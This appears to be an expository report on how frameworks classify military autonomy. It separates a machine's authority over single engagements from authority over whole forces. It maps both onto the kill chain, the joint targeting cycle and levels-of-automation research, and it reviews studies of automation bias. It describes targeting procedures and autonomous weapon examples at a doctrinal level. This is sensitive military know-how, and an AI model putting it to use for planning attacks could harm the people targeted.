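# Frameworks that classify military autonomy by function, from single engagements to the command of forces

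## Two kinds of military authority that a machine can be given

Military autonomy is the ability of machines to carry out military tasks without human input when they act. For example, a missile can steer itself onto a ship that a pilot has picked out, a drone can search a valley for a tank, and a program in a headquarters can match dozens of units to dozens of jobs. Armies, regulators and researchers have built frameworks to classify military autonomy, and many of these do so by function. A function is a task within a military process that a person or a machine can perform, such as detecting, selecting, planning or attacking.

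A commander can give a machine the power to decide a single attack or the power to direct forces across many attacks, and these powers differ in kind. A framework designed around single attacks may have no category for a machine that directs forces, and governments write their rules for the categories that such frameworks supply. Those categories are still in dispute. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the US defense department pushes to build artificial intelligence into its weapons.

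### Automation and autonomy

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine. Autonomy is narrower and means that the machine, once started, makes a decision that a person would otherwise have had to make. An autopilot that holds a fixed heading automates steering, while a drone that picks its own route to a search area has autonomy over the route.

Usage is looser than this. Paul Scharre, in the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a volume from NATO's transformation command, defines autonomy at its simplest as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Scharre adds that many writers grade machines by complexity. They call a machine "automatic" if it gives a simple mechanical response, as a tripwire or toaster does, and "automated" if it is a more elaborate system that follows rules, such as a programmable thermostat. Some writers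 keep "autonomous" for machines whose behavior nobody could predict directly from reading the code, such as a robot that taught itself to walk. The boundaries between these grades are unclear, and people disagree about where a given machine belongs.

Air defense units use the word "autonomous" in yet another way. In the US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), "autonomous operation" is the condition of a unit that has lost all communications with higher headquarters, so that its commander must take full responsibility for controlling weapons and engaging hostile targets. A human officer may then decide more alone, although the unit's radars and missiles are unchanged.

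### Capability and authority

That officer's situation shows the difference between capability, what a unit or machine can do, and authority, what it may do. Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a training paper for American commanders, notes that officers constantly use the word "authorities" although military doctrine does not define it. The paper treats authority as a permission with "left and right limits", inside which a commander has freedom of action. One of its examples is the US president's decision in March 2011 not to send ground troops into Libya, which meant that planners could not use troops the United States had.

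The gap between the two also appears at lower levels. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a base commander may defend the base with its own air defense weapons only if higher command has delegated the authority. Authority can also expand without any change in equipment. Breaking Defense (2026) reported new Pentagon guidance that lets commanders of US installations act against drones beyond the fence line and counts unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility as a threat.

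The same holds for machines. A munition with the sensors and software to find and attack a vehicle has that capability when it leaves the factory, but it has the authority only when a commander launches it with permission to attack what it finds. On another day, the commander may launch an identical munition with orders to report what it finds and wait. A commander can also authorize a weapon to do something it may do badly, such as picking out military vehicles in a crowded town.

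### Command and control

"Command" and "control" mean different things, although soldiers often use them as a single phrase. The Department of Defense dictionary defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates because of rank or assignment. Control is authority that may be less than full command and may cover only part of what a subordinate organization does. US forces base a set of formal command relationships on this difference.

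Joey Gagnard argues in *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. Gagnard divides command into authority, responsibility and decision-making, and holds that the commander remains responsible for everything that follows. The delegated task might be only to find the enemy within a defined area. In a war between major powers, with no civilians present, it might be to find and destroy targets there.

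Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, sets a stricter limit in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He proposes the principle that humans can never transfer their responsibility for decisions over the use of force to machines, because the law of war binds persons and only persons can answer for breaking it.

"Giving authority to a machine" therefore means only that a commander allows the machine's decision to take effect without anyone approving it first, while people remain answerable for the result. A machine whose recommendations take effect only when an officer accepts them has no authority in this sense, however good its advice.

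### Why the choice of category matters

Which reviews, tests and bans apply to a system depends on its category. The clearest example is the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Many autonomous weapon systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and senior approval again before fielding. The department also requires realistic testing of the weapons the directive covers. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

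Because the directive excludes mines, the US Navy's CAPTOR does not officially count as an autonomous weapon, although it had the attributes of one. Fielded in 1979, CAPTOR was anchored to the deep ocean floor and listened for submarines. As Work describes it, the mine ignored surface ships, and on detecting a hostile submarine in wartime it would release a torpedo, with no human involved after activation.

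Some exclusions depend on who is using the machine. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. The group wants a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems, and the reach of any such treaty would also depend on its definitions. The law of war still governs any attack involving a system outside the category, but that system is not subject to the review or test designed for the category.

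A single platform performs many functions, and people may keep some of them while handing over others, so sorting military autonomy by platform, such as drones, ships and crewed aircraft, doesn't work. One drone can fly itself and search an area by itself but still need a person's approval before it fires, so neither "autonomous" nor "human-controlled" describes the whole drone. Crewed aircraft raise the same difficulty, since some have a system that takes over the controls when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground.

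In the opening chapter of the Williams and Scharre volume, Scharre concludes that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. He compares a toaster with a mine. Both can work by a simple mechanical switch and run without a human once activated, so one is more dangerous than the other only because of what the switch sets off. Planning software is even harder to classify by platform, because it may have no vehicle or weapon of its own.

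### Engagement authority and force authority

Engagement authority is the right to decide to attack a particular target with a particular weapon, within a bounded place and time. The term comes from air and missile defense. The Department of Defense dictionary defines it for people, as the authority that a joint force commander holds, and may delegate to a subordinate commander, to permit an engagement decision. When the term is applied to a machine, its definition also needs the limits of place and time, because they are a large part of what keeps a weapon that selects its own targets to what its commander intended.

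The US military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. The weapon could fly out as far as 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy any target whose signature matched its library. It passed its tests, but according to Work, defense leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer.

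Force authority is the right to assign units, set tasks and priorities, and allocate weapons across many engagements. The phrase is informal. The closest official term is operational control, which includes organizing and employing forces, assigning tasks and designating objectives.

Military staffs already treat assigning a force and approving an attack as separate acts. The Department of Defense dictionary defines "commit" in air defense as assigning aircraft or missile units to prepare to engage a target, before anyone authorizes the engagement. Different officers could make these two decisions, or a machine could make either.

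Machines have long helped commanders choose which forces to use. SAGE, the computer system that directed the air defense of the continental United States from the late 1950s, combined reports from many radars into tracks of approaching aircraft, then showed its operators which defenses were in range and able to intercept. This narrowed the choice of forces, but the operators made the choice and gave the order, as Work recounts. If SAGE had issued the orders itself, it would have held some force authority.

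### Delegation A and Delegation B

In a hypothetical example, a coastal force has 24 reconnaissance drones, 36 loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they attack) and 3 missile batteries. Its commander considers two ways of handing decisions to machines.

In Delegation A, one loitering munition may choose and attack a vehicle inside a 5-by-5-kilometer area for 30 minutes without further approval. In Delegation B, planning software decides which units cover which sector of the coast and in what order the force strikes 50 targets, but a human approves each strike.

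| | Delegation A | Delegation B |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine decides | Which vehicle to attack, and when | Which units cover which sector, and the order of strikes |
| Forces under the decision | 1 munition | 24 drones, 36 munitions, 3 batteries |
| Targets under the decision | 1 vehicle | 50 targets |
| Human approval of the attack | None after launch | Before every strike |
| Authority delegated | Engagement authority | Force authority |

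Delegation A is modest by historical standards. Its 25 square kilometers are less than a sixth of the area the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could search. If the munition makes a mistake, it may destroy the wrong vehicle and kill the people in it, and no human will have had the chance to refuse. But the permission covers only one attack and lapses after half an hour.

In Delegation B, a person must consent to every attack, but the software's decisions reach much further. Suppose it sends 20 of the 24 reconnaissance drones to the northern sectors. The remaining four will find fewer targets in the south, so the officer who approves strikes will have fewer southern targets to consider. The order of the target list also matters. If each munition can attack only once, 36 munitions cannot strike 50 targets. At least 14 targets must wait for the missile batteries or go unstruck, and their place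 on the list may determine which happens.

The approving officer can refuse any strike, but a refusal does not move a drone from north to south. All 50 approvals could be sound individually while the force as a whole is in the wrong place. An alert commander might notice and overrule the software, but approving individual strikes does not require anyone to check where the force is deployed.

Delegation B differs from Delegation A in kind rather than degree. Delegation A lets a munition decide an attack but gives it no authority over other units. Under Delegation B, software can move the whole force but cannot release a weapon. A commander could also grant both powers, and the software would then assign the munitions and let them attack without approval.

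### Three questions for any framework

Three questions test whether a framework can tell these delegations apart.

1. What does the framework classify? It may sort whole machines, single functions, stages of a decision, or relationships between people and machines. If it sorts only weapons, the munition has a place in it and the planning software may have none.

2. Does it record how many forces or engagements a decision covers? "Selecting" describes the choice of one vehicle, and it also describes the choice of which targets, out of 50, to strike first. A framework that notes only that a machine selects would give both the same label.

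3. Does it separate the right to decide from the ability to decide? The munition in Delegation A could fly the next day under orders to find vehicles and wait for approval. Its engagement authority would be gone and its hardware and software unchanged, so a scale of technical ability would give it the same grade on both days.

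## The kill chain, the joint targeting cycle and operational planning

Armed forces already divide the work of attacking an enemy into steps and assign each step to someone, so their procedures are a natural place to look for engagement authority and force authority. The kill chain is the sequence of steps for attacking a single target. It runs inside the joint targeting cycle, in which a headquarters turns a commander's objectives into a list of targets and assigns forces to them. "Joint" means that at least two services, such as an army and an air force, take part. The objectives come from operational planning, which also produces the overall plan and the orders to units.

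American targeting doctrine is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which is open to the public. A 2024 edition has replaced it, but reading current editions online requires a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs' chart of publications in force, *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025). The six phases of the targeting cycle have kept their names, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still presents them as the 2018 edition lists them. NATO's counterpart is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), Edition B of AJP-3.9.

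### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

Soldiers abbreviate the kill chain as F2T2EA. It starts when a sensor detects something that might be a target. In the find step, intelligence staff decide whether to pursue it at once, hand it to a slower planning process, keep looking, discard it or add it to the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals. In the fix step, they use sensors to confirm what the object is, establish its exact position and estimate how long it will stay open to attack. In the track step, they keep it under observation. If they lose it, they will probably have to repeat the fix step and may have to repeat the find step.

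The target step involves the most decisions. Operations staff check that the object meets the commander's criteria, that an attack would be lawful and that no special restriction applies. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and make sure friendly forces are out of the way. An officer with the necessary authority then approves the attack. In the engage step, the order goes to a crew or launcher, and the people controlling the attack keep checking for changes that might affect the decision. In the assess step, analysts judge whether the weapon hit and whether to attack again.

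A machine can carry out all of these steps against some targets. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) gives the examples of the Phalanx gun on warships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome. All three can search for, evaluate, track and engage an incoming missile by themselves, then assess whether they destroyed it. But an incoming missile looks like little else in the sky, so it is easier to identify than a military truck on a public road, which may look like many civilian trucks.

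Other machines do only part of the work. Some unmanned combat aircraft can reportedly identify a threat and then send the data to an operator, who approves or refuses the attack. A program called DCiDE estimates collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and their property. An officer can use such an estimate, but when civilians might die, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorizing a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

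### The six phases of the joint targeting cycle

In phase 1, the joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, sets objectives and issues targeting guidance. In the guidance, the commander ranks the kinds of target, lists the permitted actions and names anyone else who may validate targets or approve the target list. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, a political body made up of the member states' representatives, approves broad sets of targets, such as air defenses or military supplies, before the cycle begins.

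In phase 2, target development, staff study how the enemy's forces work as a system and which parts matter most. An air defense network, for instance, depends on radars, missile sites, airfields, fuel and communications. According to Ekelhof, this analysis can take many months, and it is politically sensitive for NATO to study countries with which it is not in conflict. Staff then vet each target by checking the intelligence behind it, and validate it by confirming that it is lawful and serves the objectives.

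The result is a ranked list of targets for a set period, which the commander approves. A draft can hold more targets than the force can attack in that time, so staff draw a "cut line" below the ones they expect the force to attack. Targets above the line may still not be attacked, and new priorities can bring in targets from below it.

Phase 3, capabilities analysis, matches weapons to targets. Specialists work out where each target is vulnerable, how many weapons of a given type would produce the desired effect, and what else those weapons might damage. Their estimates hold only under the assumed conditions and don't cover whether the aircraft or missile will survive to reach the target, which planners must work out separately.

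In phase 4, planners assign specific units, munitions and intelligence sensors to specific targets and set the timing. The commander approves, rejects or changes the draft list, and staff issue orders. The force might not strike targets in ranked order, because some attacks must come first to make others possible. For example, it might destroy a radar of modest value early so that its aircraft can reach a high-value headquarters.

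In phase 5, units plan their own missions in detail and carry them out. The kill chain is part of this phase. In phase 6, analysts assess whether the attacks have brought the force closer to its objectives, and the commander can revise the guidance accordingly. Staffs often work on several phases at once.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting covers known targets that a headquarters has planned to attack. Some are scheduled for a specific time. Others are "on call", meaning the force has prepared an attack but will launch it only once it locates the target. Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. These include known targets that planners had left off the current list and targets that nobody expected to find.

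The kill chain is the procedure for dynamic targeting. Units also follow its steps for planned targets, but mainly to confirm that earlier decisions are still valid.

An attack in Afghanistan in September 2003, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff use as an example, combined preparation with quick decisions. An American-led task force had prioritized a target in the Sami Ghar mountains. Its intelligence manager assigned sensors and informants to study the target's movements, while other teams broadcast warnings telling civilians to avoid the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Staff assessed the risk of collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and killed eight people.

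That evening a drone also detected about 25 Taliban fighters leaving through a narrow valley, and headquarters used the sighting to plan further attacks. The clearance to fire applied to one target, but the assignment of sensors had already determined where the task force was likely to find targets.

In dynamic targeting, a force may identify a target after the mission has started. NATO (2016) listed members' reservations about an earlier edition of its doctrine, including Italy's view that a force makes a positive identification during mission execution only in dynamic targeting, at the fix step. On this view, people identify planned targets before the mission starts. A machine that pursues targets of opportunity may have to identify them itself.

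### From mission analysis to orders

The American joint planning process, described in Joint Publication 5-0, begins when a commander receives a task or expects one. The staff first analyze the mission by establishing what the force must achieve, which units are available and what limits apply. They then develop several courses of action. A force defending a coast, for example, might spread its units along the beaches or hold most of them inland as a reserve.

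The staff test each course of action in a wargame against the enemy's likely responses and compare the results. The commander approves one, and the staff turn it into a plan or order that sets out where each unit should go and what it should do.

The commander's first targeting guidance comes from the mission analysis, and the finished order makes clear which kinds of target matter most. Targeting can also inform planning, since an estimate of what the available weapons can do may influence the choice of a course of action.

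### Where the two authorities fall

Engagement authority belongs to the "target" and "engage" steps of the kill chain. Force authority spans operational planning and the first four phases of the targeting cycle, where people set objectives, rank targets, match weapons to them and assign units.

| Step | Decision | Who normally makes it | Engagements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational planning | Which units do what, and where | Joint force commander, on staff advice | The whole operation |
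| Phase 1: objectives and guidance | What the attacks must achieve and which kinds of target come first | Joint force commander | The whole operation |
| Phase 2: target development | Which targets are valid and how they rank | Staffs nominate; the commander or a delegate approves | All targets on the list |
| Phase 3: capabilities analysis | Which weapons suit each target | Specialists and the commander of each service's forces | All targets under analysis |
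| Phase 4: force assignment | Which units attack which targets, and when | Planners propose; commanders approve | All attacks in the period |
| Phase 5: find | Whether a detection may be a target | Intelligence staff | Usually one |
| Phase 5: fix | What the object is and where it is | Intelligence staff | Usually one |
| Phase 5: track | Which sensors keep watching | Intelligence and operations staff | Usually one |
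| Phase 5: target | Whether to attack, and with what | Officer with engagement authority | Usually one |
| Phase 5: engage | Whether to carry out the attack or stop it | Controllers and crew | Usually one |
| Phase 5: assess | Whether the weapon worked | Intelligence staff | Usually one |
| Phase 6: combat assessment | Whether the attacks are achieving the objectives | Staffs and commanders | All recent attacks |

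The people in the third column vary between units. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025), for example, is written so that Marines can use it as a foundation for building or modifying their unit's process.

A decision-maker's rank does not reliably indicate which kind of authority a decision involves. The president or the secretary of defense must approve attacks on some politically sensitive targets, each of which may be a single building, while a planner far below them can propose how to distribute munitions across a whole list of targets.

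A single decision can also involve both authorities. A time-sensitive target is one a commander considers so dangerous or valuable that the force should attack it as soon as possible, even if this means diverting aircraft and sensors from other missions. Approving the attack then leaves those missions with fewer forces. A system that redirected the nearest aircraft to each sighting would exercise some force authority, even though it dealt with one target at a time.

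### Control before the moment of attack

Much of the debate over autonomous weapons concerns the moment of attack and what the Red Cross calls the critical functions, selecting and attacking targets. Ekelhof argues that this focus misrepresents how militaries exercise control. Most of the work of selecting targets is complete before phase 5 of the joint targeting cycle, when nobody has yet launched a weapon. By then, political representatives have approved the target sets, analysts have studied the enemy's systems, lawyers have reviewed the targets and a commander has approved the list.

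She estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Software that influences their work therefore influences which targets the force attacks, even if it is not connected to a weapon. She proposes moving the debate from autonomous weapons to "autonomous targeting".

Ekelhof draws on documents, targeting courses, wargames, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. This evidence is a good basis for describing how Western militaries organize targeting, but it does not measure how often a later check catches an earlier mistake. She also sets aside self-defense, where a crew may have seconds to respond and no elaborate process precedes the shot, so her account fits a planned air campaign much better than a warship under missile attack.

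Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal scholar, reaches a similar conclusion in his chapter of the Williams and Scharre volume, where he follows NATO's 2008 targeting doctrine. He looks for the point after which people can no longer influence the violent effects of an attack. That point comes when a sniper pulls the trigger, or when operators can no longer feasibly reprogram a cruise missile in flight. For a weapon that searches an area for tanks and attacks them, it comes at launch.

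Roorda calls the choice to pass this point the central decision. The person who makes it must be satisfied that the effects will comply with the law and orders. That judgment depends on the situation at the time, how the weapon is likely to behave, what might change before it strikes, and how accurate the intelligence is. If doubts remain, the commander can shrink the search area, shorten the mission, gather more intelligence or choose another weapon.

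The legal part of the argument is that the law of war requires a lawful result but does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. A weapon that cannot tell them apart could be lawful in a desert where its user had good reason to expect only tanks.

This reasoning makes Delegation A easier to defend in some places than in others. A car moving at 60 kilometers an hour crosses a 5-kilometer area in five minutes. During a 30-minute mission near a busy road, all the vehicles the commander knew about at launch could leave and others could take their place. The risk would be smaller near a closed military road. A human decides to launch in both cases, but that decision gives the commander much less control over the outcome when traffic is heavy.

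Roorda also notes that a more sophisticated weapon may be able to operate lawfully in more complicated surroundings, but that a commander who does not understand how it will respond may restrict it more tightly.

### Can a long process dilute control?

If many people share control, each may assume that someone else has checked the target. This can happen under American doctrine, which makes vetting a target with the intelligence agencies optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would overload the analysts.

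Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in the daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing", attacking whatever comes next on the list without thinking about strategy. The danger is greater for a force that has studied few targets before a war, because it may run out of them within days or weeks and then mostly react to events.

The process guards against this by having different people look for different faults, and the target step includes another check on whether an attack is lawful and still useful. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on joint fires recommends that guidance come from the top while subordinates develop the targets, which gives each level a reason to question the other's work.

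These defenses work better when the checks are independent. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one wrong target in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one wrong target in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on the same faulty file, the second and third may miss everything the first missed. One in ten would then get through, a hundred times as many, even though the number of human decisions is the same.

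The objection therefore weakens any claim that more steps mean more control, but it does not refute Ekelhof's description of the process. She accepts part of the objection. She expects that better information could increase human control, but warns that carelessly introducing autonomous technologies into targeting could cause an "unacceptable loss of control". If one program wrote the file that every reviewer read, its errors could pass through the whole process even though a person approved each stage.

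### Delegations A and B on the map

Delegation A takes place entirely in phase 5. The munition finds a vehicle, fixes and tracks it, determines that it qualifies as a target and attacks it. People make the decisions in the earlier phases, including the area and the kind of vehicle. This is dynamic targeting because nobody has picked out the particular vehicle in advance. According to Roorda, dynamic targeting requires approval from an officer with engagement authority. In Delegation A, that officer's approval covers any vehicle that fits the description, and the munition selects which one to attack.

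In delegation B, the software's tasks come mostly before phase 5. Deciding which units cover which sector of the coast is operational planning and force assignment. The software also puts the 50 targets in order, which combines the ranking of phase 2 with the sequencing of phase 4, and its ranking helps determine which targets fall below the cut line. The human still gives approval in the target step.

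That approval is a weak check on the list as a whole, because targets often depend on one another. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders that removing one target can make an entire list ineffective. Suppose the software plans to destroy a radar and then send aircraft past it to strike five depots. An officer may have good reasons to refuse the strike on the radar, but would have to review the whole plan to see that refusing it makes the five later strikes more dangerous or impossible.

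The doctrine thus places the two delegations in different parts of the process, which differ in how many engagements a decision covers. But it classifies tasks by their place in the cycle, whether a person or a program performs them. Knowing that ranking targets is part of phase 2 therefore doesn't show a commander how much of it software may do.

Delegation B is also a hard case for Roorda's argument, which relies on people doing the planning before the central decision. In a footnote, Roorda makes an exception for machines that take over the entire process, from setting goals to deciding when and where to launch, and calls the idea disturbing but unrealistic. Delegation B falls between the human process Roorda describes and this exception, because people still set the goals. Militaries already use AI tools for parts of their planning.

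## Stages and levels of automation in military decisions

Since the 1970s, human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have tried to describe how much of a task a machine performs. They began by assigning each task a level of automation, on a scale from fully human to fully machine. Later they divided tasks into stages, each with its own level, whereas targeting doctrine does not assign levels of automation.

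### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate such vehicles, their sensors and their mechanical arms from a distance. Later researchers usually give the ten levels in roughly this form:

1. The human does everything without help from the computer.
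2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the human vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then tells the human.
8. It acts, and tells the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it determines that it should.
10. It decides and acts on everything, ignoring the human.

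At levels 2 to 4, the human still decides, and the levels differ in how far the computer narrows the options. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what information the human receives after the computer acts.

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 is especially important. At both levels the computer has selected an action and an officer can prevent it, but only a level 6 system goes ahead if the officer is distracted or loses the radio link.

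Researchers have concentrated on the lower part of the scale. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), designed a drone surveillance experiment with four settings: manual, advice, consent and veto. They left out level 8 and above because they expected people to keep supervising drones for the foreseeable future. They also cite a 2002 experiment by Ruff and others in which performance improved most when the machine needed the operator's consent to act. Manual control did not reduce the operator's workload, and the highest level left the operator too removed from the task to intervene well.

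A level describes a single task, so a drone that searches by itself but needs human approval to fire is at level 7 or above for searching and level 5 for firing.

### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of making and carrying out a decision into four stages. These stages resemble the observe, orient, decide, act loop that many officers learn.

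- **Information acquisition** is sensing and gathering data, as when a radar turns itself toward a possible aircraft.
- **Information analysis** is working out what the data mean, for example by predicting where the aircraft will go.
- **Decision selection** is choosing what to do about it.
- **Action implementation** is doing it.

Each stage can have any level of automation from low to high, so a system has a profile of four values. Suppose one system finds and classifies vehicles, and a soldier then chooses a target and fires. In another, soldiers find and classify the vehicles, and the machine chooses one and fires. Both systems automate half of the stages, so they could receive the same overall score, but their profiles are opposites (high-high-low-low and low-low-high-high) and they fail in different ways. The first may label a bus as a truck, but the soldier can still notice the error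 before firing. The second may choose badly among correctly identified vehicles and fire before anyone has a chance to object.

The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate. A designer first considers how a proposed profile would affect users' workload and grasp of the situation, and whether they would trust the machine too much or lose skills they no longer practice. The designer then weighs how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of its mistakes would be.

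That last step is the reason for caution about high automation of risky decisions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens treated risk as the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. A program that sorts supply requests and a program that picks targets might be wrong equally often, but the second one's errors can kill people. They argued that high automation of the first two stages could be acceptable even in dangerous work, provided that a person still made the decision. A person who only watches a machine decide may also lose track of events and be slow to notice a mistake. A 2003 design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role because they cannot stay aware of what a system is doing by passively watching it.

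The paper makes an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond, such as those in which a nuclear reactor shuts itself down. A warship's gun firing at an incoming missile fits the exception, while a planned strike on a depot usually does not.

### Early experiments with imperfect aids

Experiments on military tasks gave this caution some support. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft in a simulated air defense task, using an aid that was sometimes wrong. Some participants received status information, which was data about the aircraft that they had to interpret themselves, while others received a recommendation. The aid's mistakes harmed decisions more when people had received recommendations, so in the terms of the later model, errors at the decision stage did more harm than errors at the analysis stage.

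Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested this more closely in 2007. In their simulation of a "sensor-to-shooter" task, 18 participants had a few seconds to match friendly artillery units with enemy targets. One aid only listed the possible pairings with the relevant data. Of the three decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, another showed the best three and the third showed only the best. The aids were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

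People worked faster with correct advice than without help. When the more reliable aids made a mistake, accuracy fell further with any of the three decision aids than with the plain list. With the less reliable aids, mistakes hurt performance whichever kind of help people had. An aid that is usually right may therefore be more dangerous when it is wrong, because its users have stopped checking. The researchers recommended letting users inspect the raw data when designers could not guarantee a reliable recommendation. The study tested eighteen people on a simplified task, so it is weak evidence about a real headquarters, although its result agrees with the one from 1990.

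*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight simulation in which the computer located and identified the target, and either the pilot or the computer controlled weapon release. Pilots who kept control of release responded faster on a separate monitoring task. The study recommends leaving release to the pilot based on measured performance alone, without legal or ethical arguments.

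### Separate levels for separate tasks

An operator with several drones performs many tasks, and each could have its own profile. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes a simulation built on this idea and funded by the US Air Force. Its designers defined multiple levels, from manual to fully autonomous, for each of four tasks: allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. An operator could let the software distribute jobs among the drones while keeping every weapon under manual control. Allocation is a small case of force authority and weapon control is close to engagement authority, so these settings separate the two better than one level for the whole system could.

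The Air Force Research Laboratory then used the simulation for a series of experiments, which *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes. The first experiment varied the level of routing automation and had participants supervise either one vehicle or three. Participants took longer at the high level of automation because they spent time checking an aid they knew was imperfect.

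In the next experiment, participants assigned incoming imaging jobs to drones and then rerouted the drones, with low or high automation of each step. They finished both steps faster when the two levels matched. Matching levels also worked better in a follow-up with a heavier workload. With mixed levels, participants were more prone to mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is doing.

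A practical objection to fine-grained profiles is that a designer might set the ideal level of automation for every task and still produce a system whose operators can't remember which decisions are theirs.

The Air Force's title refers to "adaptive" levels, which change during a mission. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested one way of changing them. Participants identified targets from a drone, guided a ground vehicle, answered radio messages and watched a map for units that had moved. Some worked without help, and others had a target recognition aid throughout. In the adaptive condition, the aid came on only when a participant was missing too many changes on the map. Constant and adaptive help both improved the detection of changes and reduced workload, but adaptive help had a larger effect on each.

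The map task is relevant to Delegation B, which relies on an officer to notice where the units are and catch a badly placed force. People are poor at this when something else draws their attention. In an earlier experiment by Durlach, which Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser cite, participants detected 79 percent of changes to the icons on a command map, but 37 percent when another event, such as a closing window, occurred at the same time.

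### Recent experiments on AI advice about targets

Over-reliance on a machine's advice is now called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

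In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following the AI when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to how often civilians changed theirs.

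Military training is one possible explanation, but the groups differed in other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice rounds, while the civilians were right 52 percent of the time, little better than chance, which gave them more reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so it probably isn't due to skill alone.

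Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems, because the number of rounds in the analysis suggests that the figure includes cases in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Leaving the decision to people protects against the machine's errors, but people can also reject good advice, with deadly results. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as an airliner, but the crew overrode it and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

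Two aids with the same four-stage profile may also affect people differently. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) treats speed as a separate variable. Its participants fly a simulated drone and sort targets from non-targets while an AI colors the aiming mark red or blue. One version of the AI is right 90 percent of the time but responds about a second late, when the participant may already have formed an opinion.

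For *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people a surveillance mission with an AI partner. Beforehand, some read documentation about the AI, some trained with it and the rest had no introduction. Those who had trained with it were more willing to take risks and try different ways of controlling it, but reported a weaker understanding of how it worked internally.

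### Recent experiments on AI advice about forces

Other tests cover planning, such as the US Air Force's DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which officers who manage air battles work alongside software that proposes courses of action. The US Department of War, the current name of the defense department, reported that in DASH 2, held in August 2025, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that these were about as accurate as people's.

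Each problem has about 300 options. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need more than 16 hours to read the options for all the problems. A program that lists every option is formally only at level 2, and the human has the widest possible choice. In practice, the officer would depend on the software to rank or filter the list, which moves the system toward level 3 or 4.

According to a general cited in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, the algorithms worked roughly 400 times faster than people, but not all their plans were viable. The department mentioned one case in which 70 percent of recommendations were valid, and said a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 out of 300 options would be invalid.

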